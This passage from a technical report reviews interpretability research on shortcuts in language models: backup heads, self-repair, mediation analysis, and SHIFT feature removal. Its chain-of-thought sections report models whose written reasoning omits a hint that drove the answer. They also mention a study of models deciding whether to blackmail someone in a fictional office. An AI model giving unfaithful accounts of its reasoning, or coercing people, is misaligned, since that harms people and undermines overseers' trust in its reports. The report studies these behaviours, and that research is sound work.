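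A positive value means each component matters more once the other is removed, as with the two MLPs. A negative value means each matters less, as when one supplies the other's input. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a head that detects the repeated name have negative values.

Each total indirect effect in the formula also includes the component's interaction with its bypass. Patching every head separately, even in both directions, therefore doesn't determine the effect of patching a group of heads together. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million cross-interaction terms.

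Interactions between components can be large in total. Ablating the 26 circuit heads, by giving them their activations from the corrupted prompt, lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated, so these heads push the model towards the correct name in the first case and the wrong name in the second. Ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't explain the result.

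The result makes faithfulness, a common measure of circuit quality, harder to interpret. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. A good score doesn't show that the rest of the network has no influence, since positive and negative terms may cancel.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first noticed cross-interactions because of a surprising result in the original circuit study. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their contributions, and one negative name mover began to help. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of the heads that promoted the right name after the removal as backup name movers.

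Such compensation is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it between attention layers in a model recalling facts. This puzzled them because self-repair protects the model from damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for individual attention heads across model sizes and families, using ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head usually still had a small effect.

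The group measurements in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* only partly support the idea that negative interactions explain backup heads. A negative interaction means that a head contributes less when the rest of the model is working. Four of the eight backups behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 has only a slight negative interaction, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. L11H2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24), although its interaction is almost exactly zero. A head's own interaction measures its relationship with all the other components together, so it can't identify which component the head backs up.

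*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for backup heads directly. It measures how much ablating each head changes the output, repeats the measurement after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by the increase. If we pick one of the eight labelled backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, reduced the 94% to 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage.

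Gong and colleagues' results don't match those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues for every head, probably in part because the experiments differ. Gong and colleagues set activations to zero and measure changes across the whole output distribution, whereas the earlier study inserted activations from another prompt and compared two names. How researchers remove heads can affect which other heads count as backups.

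*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that backups are counterweights, which already push against the main component's signal in the intact model, and that they don't switch on at all. Removing the signal removes what they were pushing against. The paper tests this by gradually varying the signal in four models that judged whether statements were true. If a backup switches on, its response should stay flat until some threshold and then rise, whereas a counterweight's response should change steadily.

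Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 downstream components. The response had a reliable slope in 68 of them, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at two intermediate levels fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch for most of these components. It doesn't prove that the response is exactly linear, as they acknowledge, and they tested mainly one task.

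*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no strong backups for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched the rest of the model with the same method. That method relied on gradients and looked for a compact circuit, so it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

### A shortcut that acts only as a fallback

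Self-repair could cause a test to miss a shortcut. Suppose a model normally answers "contradiction" because it detects a conflict between two sentences, and falls back on the word "not" only when it detects no conflict. Let $m$ be 1 if the model detects a conflict and $x$ be 1 if "not" is present. The fallback component computes $B = x(1 - m)$, and the output is $Y = m + B$. Adding a "not" that creates a conflict changes both $x$ and $m$ from 0 to 1.

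| Change made to the run with "not" | $m$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch $B$ to its baseline value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch $m$ to its baseline value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$B$ is 0 in the runs with and without "not", so patching it does nothing in either direction. Its pure effect, total effect and interaction with the bypass are all zero. Only the cross-interaction between $m$ and $B$, which is 1, distinguishes $B$ from a component that plays no part in the task. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component as long as the main route is intact.

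Their proof shows only that such cases are possible. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many fallbacks respond in proportion to the main signal and may leave some trace in the intact model. But a weak trace is easy to miss among hundreds of heads.

The pure direct effect of the whole input change reveals this fallback, as it did for the $\max$ rule, because $B$ can respond while $m$ stays at 0. The failure comes from patching $B$ by itself. A simpler check uses sentences in which "not" appears without creating a conflict, since $B$ is then active in an ordinary run and patching can locate it.

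The same problem affects repairs. If a researcher removes one shortcut and another takes over, the components that carry the second may have had no measurable effect before the repair. Searching again for other cues after each repair is therefore worthwhile.

### Should each component get a single score?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should use interaction as a diagnostic rather than try to eliminate it. A large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign is a clue to why. In the indirect-object circuit, name movers mostly have negative interactions, while the heads that supply their information have positive ones.

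An interaction is more reliable as a warning of distortion than as a clue to how components are related. Negative name movers also have positive interactions, but theirs arise because these heads hurt performance and other heads partly counteract them when the model runs on the clean sentence. The signs are easy to interpret in this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups by ablating combinations of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that when a function is spread over many components, each interaction will mix several relationships.

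Searching a large model still requires some way to rank its components. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to account for interactions in a single ranking. They patch several heads at once, and can hold later heads at their clean values to stop them from compensating. On the indirect-object task, ordinary noising gives the backups as a group a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). Holding later heads fixed reverses the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

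On broader tests the improvement was small. The tests covered five tasks in three models and scored rankings on how well a small circuit preserves performance, how much removing it hurts, and how little that removal damages other tasks. With one standard configuration per model, the paper's method averaged 0.59, 0.65 and 0.48 on these measures, compared with 0.59, 0.64 and 0.47 for ordinary single-head noising scores ranked with their signs. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. The method's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

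There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one number is enough. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) consider an output that is 1 when an odd number of three switches are on. No switch or pair of switches helps predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some standard pairwise scores are therefore zero, while others spread the three-way effect over pairs that have no effect of their own. They note that this is one constructed case, not a general impossibility result.

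Their alternative describes each component by the least and the most it adds in any context, and by what it adds alone. Testing every context is feasible for the ten heads they chose from the indirect-object circuit, which have 1,024 combinations, but not for a whole model. They found that L9H6 can make predictions worse in its least favourable context, which agrees with its negative score under noising.

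A Shapley score doesn't require choosing a direction, but it splits each pairwise interaction equally between the two components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an approximate Shapley score, which leaves out groups of three or more heads, to decide which heads to prune. This may be adequate for pruning but not for finding a fallback, because the equal split makes it impossible to tell from the score whether a head acts alone or only when another is missing.

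For a shortcut test, ranking components under both noising and denoising is better than using either ranking alone and takes little extra work. In the indirect-object circuit, the top 26 heads under noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 under denoising include 14. Together the two lists include 23. The other three have strongly negative effects, which put them among the last four heads in both rankings, so checking both ends of each ranking would find the whole circuit. A dormant component would still be missed, so the search should also include runs with the intended route switched off.

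## Can the division be measured without opening the network?

Searching for a shortcut among attention heads is slow, and it can miss a component that does nothing until another one fails. Dividing an effect would be easier if the mediators were already visible, as they are in fairness research, where an applicant's choice of department can be a mediator. Language model researchers have tried using the wording of a question and the reasoning a model writes before it answers as mediators. These tests need no access to activations, but they need a way to change one visible path while holding the other fixed.

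### Paths that people have already labelled

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as the effect of a sensitive attribute, such as gender, along paths that people consider unacceptable. They then train a predictor and constrain this effect to stay close to zero. Chiappa and Gillam, whose Berkeley admissions example came up earlier, apply the same idea to individual decisions. In both cases, someone decides which paths are permitted before any calculation starts.

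*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to shortcuts in visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture. Models often answer from the question alone. Asked about the colour of some bananas, a model may answer "yellow" without using the picture. Niu and colleagues treat the direct route from question to answer as the shortcut. They train a branch that receives only the question alongside the branch that combines question and picture. When the model answers, they subtract from each answer's score the score it gets when the picture is withheld.

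For example, suppose a picture shows green bananas, and the full model scores "yellow" at 3.5 and "green" at 3.0. With the question alone, the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. Subtracting these leaves 0.5 for "yellow" and 2.5 for "green", which gives the right answer. The subtracted part is the pure direct effect of the question. The remainder is a total indirect effect, so any interaction between the question and the picture counts as legitimate.

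The method works because the designers built a separate branch for the shortcut. Subtracting that branch's effect can remove too much, because a question carries legitimate information about its answer. If the bananas are yellow but the photograph is too blurry to add much, the model may answer with a rarer colour.

### Separating meaning from wording

An ordinary language model has no separate branch for wording. Han and colleagues try to separate the effects of meaning and wording by editing the question, for example by blanking different words in "What is 50 times 20?" and comparing the results. They call a question's core meaning its deep structure and its form of expression its surface structure, and treat both as mediators between the question and the answer. They call the effect through meaning the direct effect and the effect through wording the indirect effect.

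Let $T = 1$ be an edit that changes both meaning and wording, and $T = 0$ one that changes only the wording. Let $s(T)$ be the wording after the edit and $Y_0$ the answer to the original question. The direct effect is then the total effect minus the indirect one:

$$DCE = E[Y(1, s(1)) - Y_0] - E[Y(0, s(1)) - Y_0].$$

As in the earlier example, no sentence can supply $Y(0, s(1))$, which combines the original meaning with the wording of a question whose meaning has changed. Han and colleagues use $Y(0, s(0))$ instead, the answer after a similar edit that leaves the meaning alone. Many answers are words and can't be subtracted, so they record only whether the answer changed. Their approximate direct causal effect is

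$$ADCE = P(\text{change} \mid T = 1) - P(\text{change} \mid T = 0).$$

The last term, the approximate indirect causal effect (AICE), measures sensitivity to wording. Han and colleagues point out that their direct effect is a total direct effect and their indirect effect is a pure indirect effect, so any interaction is counted as part of the effect of meaning.

They test only those questions that a model first answered correctly, and edit each question in one of two ways. For two-digit multiplication, school arithmetic problems (the GSM8K dataset) and word unscrambling, they blank out a word from a list of meaning-bearing words, such as a digit or "times". For comparison, they blank out the nearest word that isn't on the list.

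For commonsense questions and questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrites the question so that the correct answer changes. It then edits the new question as little as possible to make the original answer correct again. Claude checks each rewritten question by answering it, and redoes the rewrite if the answer isn't the one required.

The tests covered twelve models from 2023 and 2024 in the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families. ADCE was positive for most of them and rose with accuracy. A linear fit to accuracy explained 78% to 98% of the variation in ADCE, depending on the task. By this measure, closed models such as GPT-4o depended more on meaning than on wording. Open models were more sensitive to wording, though larger ones were less so.

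Llama-3-8b was an exception on the sentence task, with an accuracy of 46% and an ADCE of −0.07. Fine-tuning raised these to 74% and 0.32. A prompt with instructions and two worked examples raised them to 77% and 0.46 without fine-tuning. A low ADCE can therefore result from a model's failure to identify the task rather than from reliance on a shortcut.

In the experiment most relevant to shortcuts, Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama-3 models to detect toxic online comments and varied how strongly the mention of an identity group predicted the label. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy stayed high on test comments that followed the pattern, but ADCE fell. This is good evidence that ADCE responds to a planted shortcut. But an editor can remove the mention, so comparing matched comments with and without it would measure the same reliance more directly.

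### Does the substitute measure what it replaces?

A mismatch between the two edits distorts both estimates. Suppose blanking a number changes 40% of answers through damage to the wording alone, while blanking the neighbouring word changes only 25%. ADCE is then 15 percentage points too high and AICE 15 points too low, so ADCE minus AICE is 30 points too high.

Han and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data in which they could calculate the true effects, and the estimates followed the same trends. But they used the same altered surface value for both terms, which makes $s(0)$ equal to $s(1)$ by construction. The test therefore can't show whether two differently damaged sentences are similar enough.

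The rewritten questions give more reason for doubt. One original asks what people aim to do at work (the answer is "complete job"). The version with a changed meaning asks about work breaks, and the version that should preserve the meaning asks about overtime hours. The overtime question has the same answer as the original but asks something different. In another case, "Sarah has a pet. So Sarah has a dog" becomes "Sarah has a dog. Sarah has a car", because neither pair is a valid inference. If a model gets the new version wrong, the method counts this as sensitivity to wording, but the model may have found a different question harder.

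Blanking out words is cleaner but depends on the word list. Han and colleagues give "half" as an example of a word that carries the meaning of an arithmetic problem, yet their list of such words includes "twice" and "dozen" but not "half". The procedure could therefore blank out "half" and count this as a change in wording only.

Han and colleagues formally assume that deep and surface structure are independent given the question. This is trivially true, because the exact text of a question fixes both. The calculation needs the stronger assumption that the altered wording could also occur with the original meaning. Yet they say that changing the meaning always changes the wording. They argue that every wording consistent with a given meaning has some chance of occurring, but the missing counterfactual needs a wording that is inconsistent with the original meaning. The independence therefore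 holds in one direction at most, because wording can vary while meaning stays fixed, but not the reverse.

ADCE also adds little information when nearly every change in meaning changes the answer. For Llama-3-8b on multiplication, ADCE was 0.733 and AICE 0.264, which add up to 0.997. Adding spelling errors to the questions changed both numbers, but their sum stayed above 0.99. In this task, ADCE is essentially 1 minus AICE, so the claim that a model relies more on meaning than on wording means only that its answer usually stays the same when a neighbouring word is removed.

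ADCE is more accurately described as a total effect with a placebo control. It measures how much more often an answer changes when an edit destroys the meaning than when a similar edit doesn't, but it doesn't show what the model does with the meaning. A model that had memorised "50 times 20" together with its answer would change its answer when the 50 disappeared and keep it when "is" disappeared, so it would get a high ADCE without multiplying.

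### Written reasoning as a mediator

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are trained to write long ones. This text is a convenient mediator because researchers can ask a model one question, give it the reasoning it wrote for a different question, and see how it answers. Unlike Han and colleagues' missing sentence, this combination is easy to construct, provided the model accepts prewritten reasoning.

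The effect through the text is the change in the answer when only the reasoning changes, and the direct effect is the change when only the prompt changes. The direct effect includes any change in how the model processes the copied reasoning, because only the words are held fixed and the model recomputes its activations for them when the prompt changes.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this design to twelve models. They had GPT-4 write an altered version of each question, for example changing "Vulcan" to "Neptune" in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" They then swapped either the question or the reasoning and measured the drop in accuracy, using the original question's answer as the correct one. Each drop is a pure effect. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the two largest models.

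| Task | Model | Effect through the text | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (StrategyQA) | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that models don't reliably use their own reasoning, and noted that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning. In the arithmetic task, however, the altered reasoning solves a different problem from the one in the prompt, so a model that follows it gets the answer wrong. GPT-4 may have followed it less often because it detected the mismatch and solved the original problem instead. In that case, its reasoning would be more robust, even though this measure scores it as less faithful.

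For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues used reasoning written by GPT-4. Those results show whether a small model follows another model's reasoning, which may differ from how it uses its own reasoning.

### Hints that act through the text

Later studies mostly change a hint and keep the question the same. A typical hint says that a professor thinks the answer is B. If B is wrong, following the hint is a shortcut, because the task is supposed to test knowledge or reasoning. The usual test checks whether the hint changes the answer and whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a large version with 12 models, 498 questions and six types of hint. A hint counts as influential if the answer changes to the one it suggests. This measures the hint's total effect, but doesn't show whether the hint acted through the written reasoning.

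Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the routes. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let the subscript $h$ mark the versions with the hint. They calculate

$$PDE = E[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad PIE = E[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)].$$

The calculation uses reasoning that doesn't mention the hint, so a positive indirect effect means the hint changed the reasoning in some other way, and that change influenced the answer. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4b on two of the datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

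Which effect was larger also depended on the type of hint. It was usually the direct effect when metadata in the prompt revealed the answer, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the suggested option.

In a repeat of the test on Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode, the indirect effect of the professor hint was reliably different from zero on StrategyQA. The indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both datasets tested, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer *less* likely. The text and the direct route can therefore have opposite effects on the answer, which the total effect alone would not show.

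Two weaknesses limit these results. Zaman and Srivastava used another model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%, so some of the reasoning judged not to mention the hint may have mentioned it. They repeated two of their other tests on reasoning without any of the hint's words, but did not report doing so for the mediation analysis. The written reasoning also sometimes states an answer, such as "so the answer is B" at the end, and a model that just copies that line will show a large indirect effect.

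In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on the last line by adding the copied reasoning one sentence at a time. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a professor's hint at a wrong answer, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence after the hint-free version of the question, let the model finish 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

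The hinted answer usually became more common gradually from sentence to sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less frequently. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small decisions about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The gradual rise is hard to explain if the model only copies a stated answer. But the experiment shows only that this can happen, not how often, because the researchers chose questions where the hint worked and reasoning that followed it.

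They also studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate when only the name is changed to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Across eight résumé prompts, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This figure comes from a regression, so it could include sentences that reflect a decision without causing it. One example they give is "Therefore, the answer is no", which nearly always precedes a rejection but has almost no causal effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision.

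### Does the model use the words it wrote?

If the text is a mediator, changing one of its steps should change the answer in a predictable way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* using chains of invented facts. Each prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow two to six of them, writing down every intermediate name. For each step, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose a substitute name that leads to a known, different final answer, then either replaced the name in the written text or left the text unchanged and patched the activations at the name's position.

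In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, patching at layer 8 in 76.9%, and patching at random other positions in only 11.3%. In an item-by-item comparison of the first two methods, 111 items changed to the predicted answer only under text editing and 14 only under patching. The paper concludes that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, especially on easy problems, where the gap was 20 percentage points.

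That conclusion depends on what we want to measure. Patching at layer 8 leaves the original name available to later tokens in the layers below, whereas editing the text removes it from every layer. If we want to know how much influence passes through the words, the model's rereading of them counts, and the higher figure may be the better estimate. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that the two methods give the model different information.

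Text editing can still make comparisons between models misleading. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching produced the predicted answer 68% of the time on two-step problems but only 30% of the time on six-step ones. In Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The problems are all artificial lookups that require a chain of steps, so the high rates may not carry over to questions a model can answer from memory.

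Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, found almost no effect in a model of the same name and size. They tested 11 models, mainly on StrategyQA. In a run with written reasoning, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without it. They then measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell ($\Delta_{cot}$), and compared this with the fall after patching the same number of random other tokens ($\Delta_{ctrl}$). Apart from a few safeguards against very small numbers, their index for each layer is

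$$CMI = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{cot} - \Delta_{ctrl})}{\Delta_{cot} + \Delta_{ctrl}}.$$

Its average over the layers was 0.000 for Qwen3-4B and 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, one of the higher values.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they use different tasks and measure different things. The comparison tokens in the index include words from the question. If patching those words lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching the reasoning also lowers it by 3, the index is zero even though the answer depends heavily on the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that attention may already have moved information from the reasoning to other positions before the patched layer. In their comparison of models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical results in every column. This suggests a copying error, so the rankings may be unreliable.

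### Why the size of the effect doesn't settle the question

A large effect through the text is easy to mistake for evidence of sound reasoning. Take an invented model whose probability of giving a wrong, hinted answer depends on the prompt and the reasoning as follows:

| Prompt | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 10% | 55% |
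| With the hint | 25% | 80% |

The total effect of the hint is 70 percentage points, made up of a pure direct effect of 15, a pure indirect effect of 45 and an interaction of 10. Most of the influence passes through the written reasoning, but all 70 points reflect reliance on a shortcut, because the hint should have had no effect. As with the actor's name in a film review, the division shows only which route the cue's influence took.

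Changing the content of the question, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem, gives a more relevant indirect effect, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is reasoning as intended. A model could write "the problem says 'altogether', so I add the numbers" and then follow that rule to the answer. Changing the numbers would change the text, and through it the answer, even though the model was still relying on a keyword.

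A small effect through the text is just as ambiguous. If a question is easy, a model may work out the answer internally by the intended method and write the explanation only because the prompt asked for one. A model may also correct a copied or edited step that is wrong, as GPT-4 may have done when given reasoning for the wrong arithmetic problem.

Edits that don't sound like the model add to this problem. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional office. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model generated from the preceding text. The model's sentences also changed the final decision more. A weak response to handwritten text therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its own reasoning.

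Repetition can also hide an effect. If two steps state the same result, removing only one may change nothing, as in the earlier $\max$ rule. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a test that alters the numbers in a step, both with the preceding steps intact and with them altered. This can reveal a step that matters only when the earlier ones fail. A model may also rewrite a sentence after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues address this by resampling until the sentence's content no longer appears anywhere in the later text.

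Separating written from unwritten reasoning may not separate intended reasoning from shortcuts. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined internal features that models used in both their written reasoning and their predictions. These features had similar causal effects whether the model wrote out its reasoning or answered directly, which suggests that a model can use the same information either way.

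## Have shortcut pathways been found inside networks?

Researchers have located components that carry a shortcut in several networks, usually after planting the cue or choosing data with a known cue. Most of these studies measure the effects of components rather than of a path, and few trace the intended reasoning for comparison. The film-review classifier from the start of this report has the most fully traced path.

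### From an actor's name to a label

Eshuijs and colleagues ran path patching on 200 positive reviews that contained the "negative" actor's name. The comparison copy of each review had a random name of the same gender and token length, so the search should skip components that respond to names in general.

They worked backwards from the output, first replacing what each attention head and MLP layer sent directly to it with the value from the random-name run. No MLP layer had much direct effect. Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest effect, followed by two heads in layer 10. They then searched for earlier components that act through these "label heads". An attention head computes keys, which help determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Patching through the values, they found mainly the first MLP layer, and patching through the keys gave nearly the same result.

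They propose that the first MLP layer adds information about the actor at the position of the name. The label heads then attend to that position from the end of the prompt and write a vector that favours one label. The strongest head did attend more to the planted name than to random ones, and its output favoured the label more strongly.

To test this explanation, they ran the classifier on reviews with random names and patched in only the proposed circuit from the run with the "negative" actor. The table shows accuracy in percent.

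| Reviews | Random name | "Negative" actor | Random name with the circuit patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| Negative | 72.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 |

The circuit alone reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. The effect through the circuit alone is a pure path-specific effect, with the random name as the baseline. The rest of the name's effect could come from other paths or from interactions between those paths and the circuit. The shares might also differ on the log-odds scale, since accuracy changes only when a review's predicted label changes.

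Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides prematurely, before it has processed the whole review. But the label heads act at the end of the prompt, where the whole review is available. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the name contributes a push towards one label regardless of the words after it. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at the name's position can't depend on later words. A word like "good" might contribute a similar push, so such processing may not be unique to shortcuts.

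They repeated the search with other actors and with names planted at other frequencies. Late heads and early MLP layers mattered each time, although the individual heads varied. Rarer names seemed to involve more components, perhaps because the model dedicates components to a shortcut only when it is common. Noise could also explain this. At the two lowest frequencies, 0.03% and 0.01% of the training set, the names in this series changed most accuracies by less than four percentage points, so there was little effect to locate.

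### Using the heads to detect and remove the shortcut

The label heads also gave Eshuijs and colleagues a way to score individual words, which they call head-based token attribution. The score of token $i$ is

$$HTA(i) = \sum_{(l,h)} A^{l,h}_{T,i} \; LD\!\left(x_i^{l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}\right),$$

where the sum runs over heads whose output strongly favours one label. $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to token $i$ from the final position $T$. The other factor is the change in logit difference that the head would cause by copying that token's vector in full. If a head pays 40% of its attention to a name, and copying the name in full would shift the logit difference by 3, the name scores 1.2.

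They tested whether these scores distinguish planted names from random ones in 1,000 positive reviews. With only one forward pass, the method separated the two about as well as LIME, a standard technique that perturbs the input many times, and left a wider gap between their scores. On reviews without planted names, it gave high scores to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", a known shortcut, but also to ordinary sentiment words such as "good". A high score therefore shows where the heads get their label information, but a person still has to judge whether that source is legitimate.

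The score isn't a path-specific effect, since it involves no intervention and covers only what the selected heads write directly. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that the score can also mislead when a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, because the full stop would then get the high score.

Switching off the label heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by the misleading actor names from 30 percentage points to 6. The "negative" name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the "positive" name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3. One possible reason is that the model processes the two names through partly different heads.

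Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Therefore, either the intended reasoning doesn't need these heads or other heads can compensate for them. Eshuijs and colleagues traced only the shortcut, so their results don't distinguish these possibilities.

### Gender in a profession classifier

Attention heads often do several jobs, so switching one off can remove more than the shortcut. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used smaller units, called features. They found these by training sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people can often recognise what it responds to. Mueller and colleagues point out that such features need not line up with individual neurons, so researchers have to train an extra module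 to find them.

Their test used short professional biographies and Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

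The repair procedure, called SHIFT, starts by estimating how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on its training data. The estimate averages gradients at several points between the feature's actual value and zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features. The researchers inspected the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero.

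| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Match with gender (%) | Accuracy in worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

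A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time, so removing the features eliminated most of the shortcut. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them using gender labels, and better for the worst-off of the four groups. Marks and colleagues also planned to judge neurons this way, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

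The comparisons don't include removing a random 55 of the 67 features, which would have been a useful control. The researchers also knew that gender was the cue. SHIFT can be used without knowing the cue, but someone who didn't know it might have judged some features differently.

Marks and colleagues describe how to estimate the effect of a connection between two features, which is close to path patching, but their repair used only the effects of individual features. These scores can't separate the shortcut from the intended reasoning, because gender and profession always agree in the training data, so features for either would improve performance. People separated them by interpreting the features, and results on the balanced test set confirmed that they were largely right.

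The 12 features they kept are in effect a hypothesis about the intended route. The classifier's accuracy after the removal supports this hypothesis, since what remained was enough to identify most professions. However, the experiment doesn't show what share of the original classifier's output came through those 12 features, or how they interacted with the other 55.

Two later papers repeated the test with different tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the subject matter and replaced human judgement with a sweep over the 1 to 200 features most responsible for gender accuracy on the balanced set. The sweep requires examples in which gender and profession disagree, which SHIFT was designed not to need. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's, using fewer features and less time,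 with predictions that match gender about 50% of the time. These replications are useful, but all three experiments use the same dataset and a cue the researchers already knew, so they provide little evidence about whether the methods can find an unsuspected shortcut.

### Inputs that differ in more than the cue

A component can also look responsible for a behaviour because it responds to something that accompanies the behaviour. Suppose a model replies to 100 prompts about politics and 100 about cooking, and 30 of the politics replies and 10 of the cooking replies are toxic. A neuron that is active on every politics prompt and no cooking prompt will be active for 75% of the toxic replies but only 44% of the others. The neuron seems related to toxicity, but within each topic it doesn't distinguish toxic replies from non-toxic ones.

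In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this when measuring which MLP layers contribute to toxic output. They had two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. For each layer, they estimated the pure indirect effect on toxicity of switching from one prompt to another.

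They did this without patching anything. As in a medical study, they recorded prompts, activations and outcomes from ordinary runs and weighted the data to estimate the outcomes they couldn't observe. To adjust for topic, they sorted the prompts into three clusters and chose weights $\pi_i$ that solve

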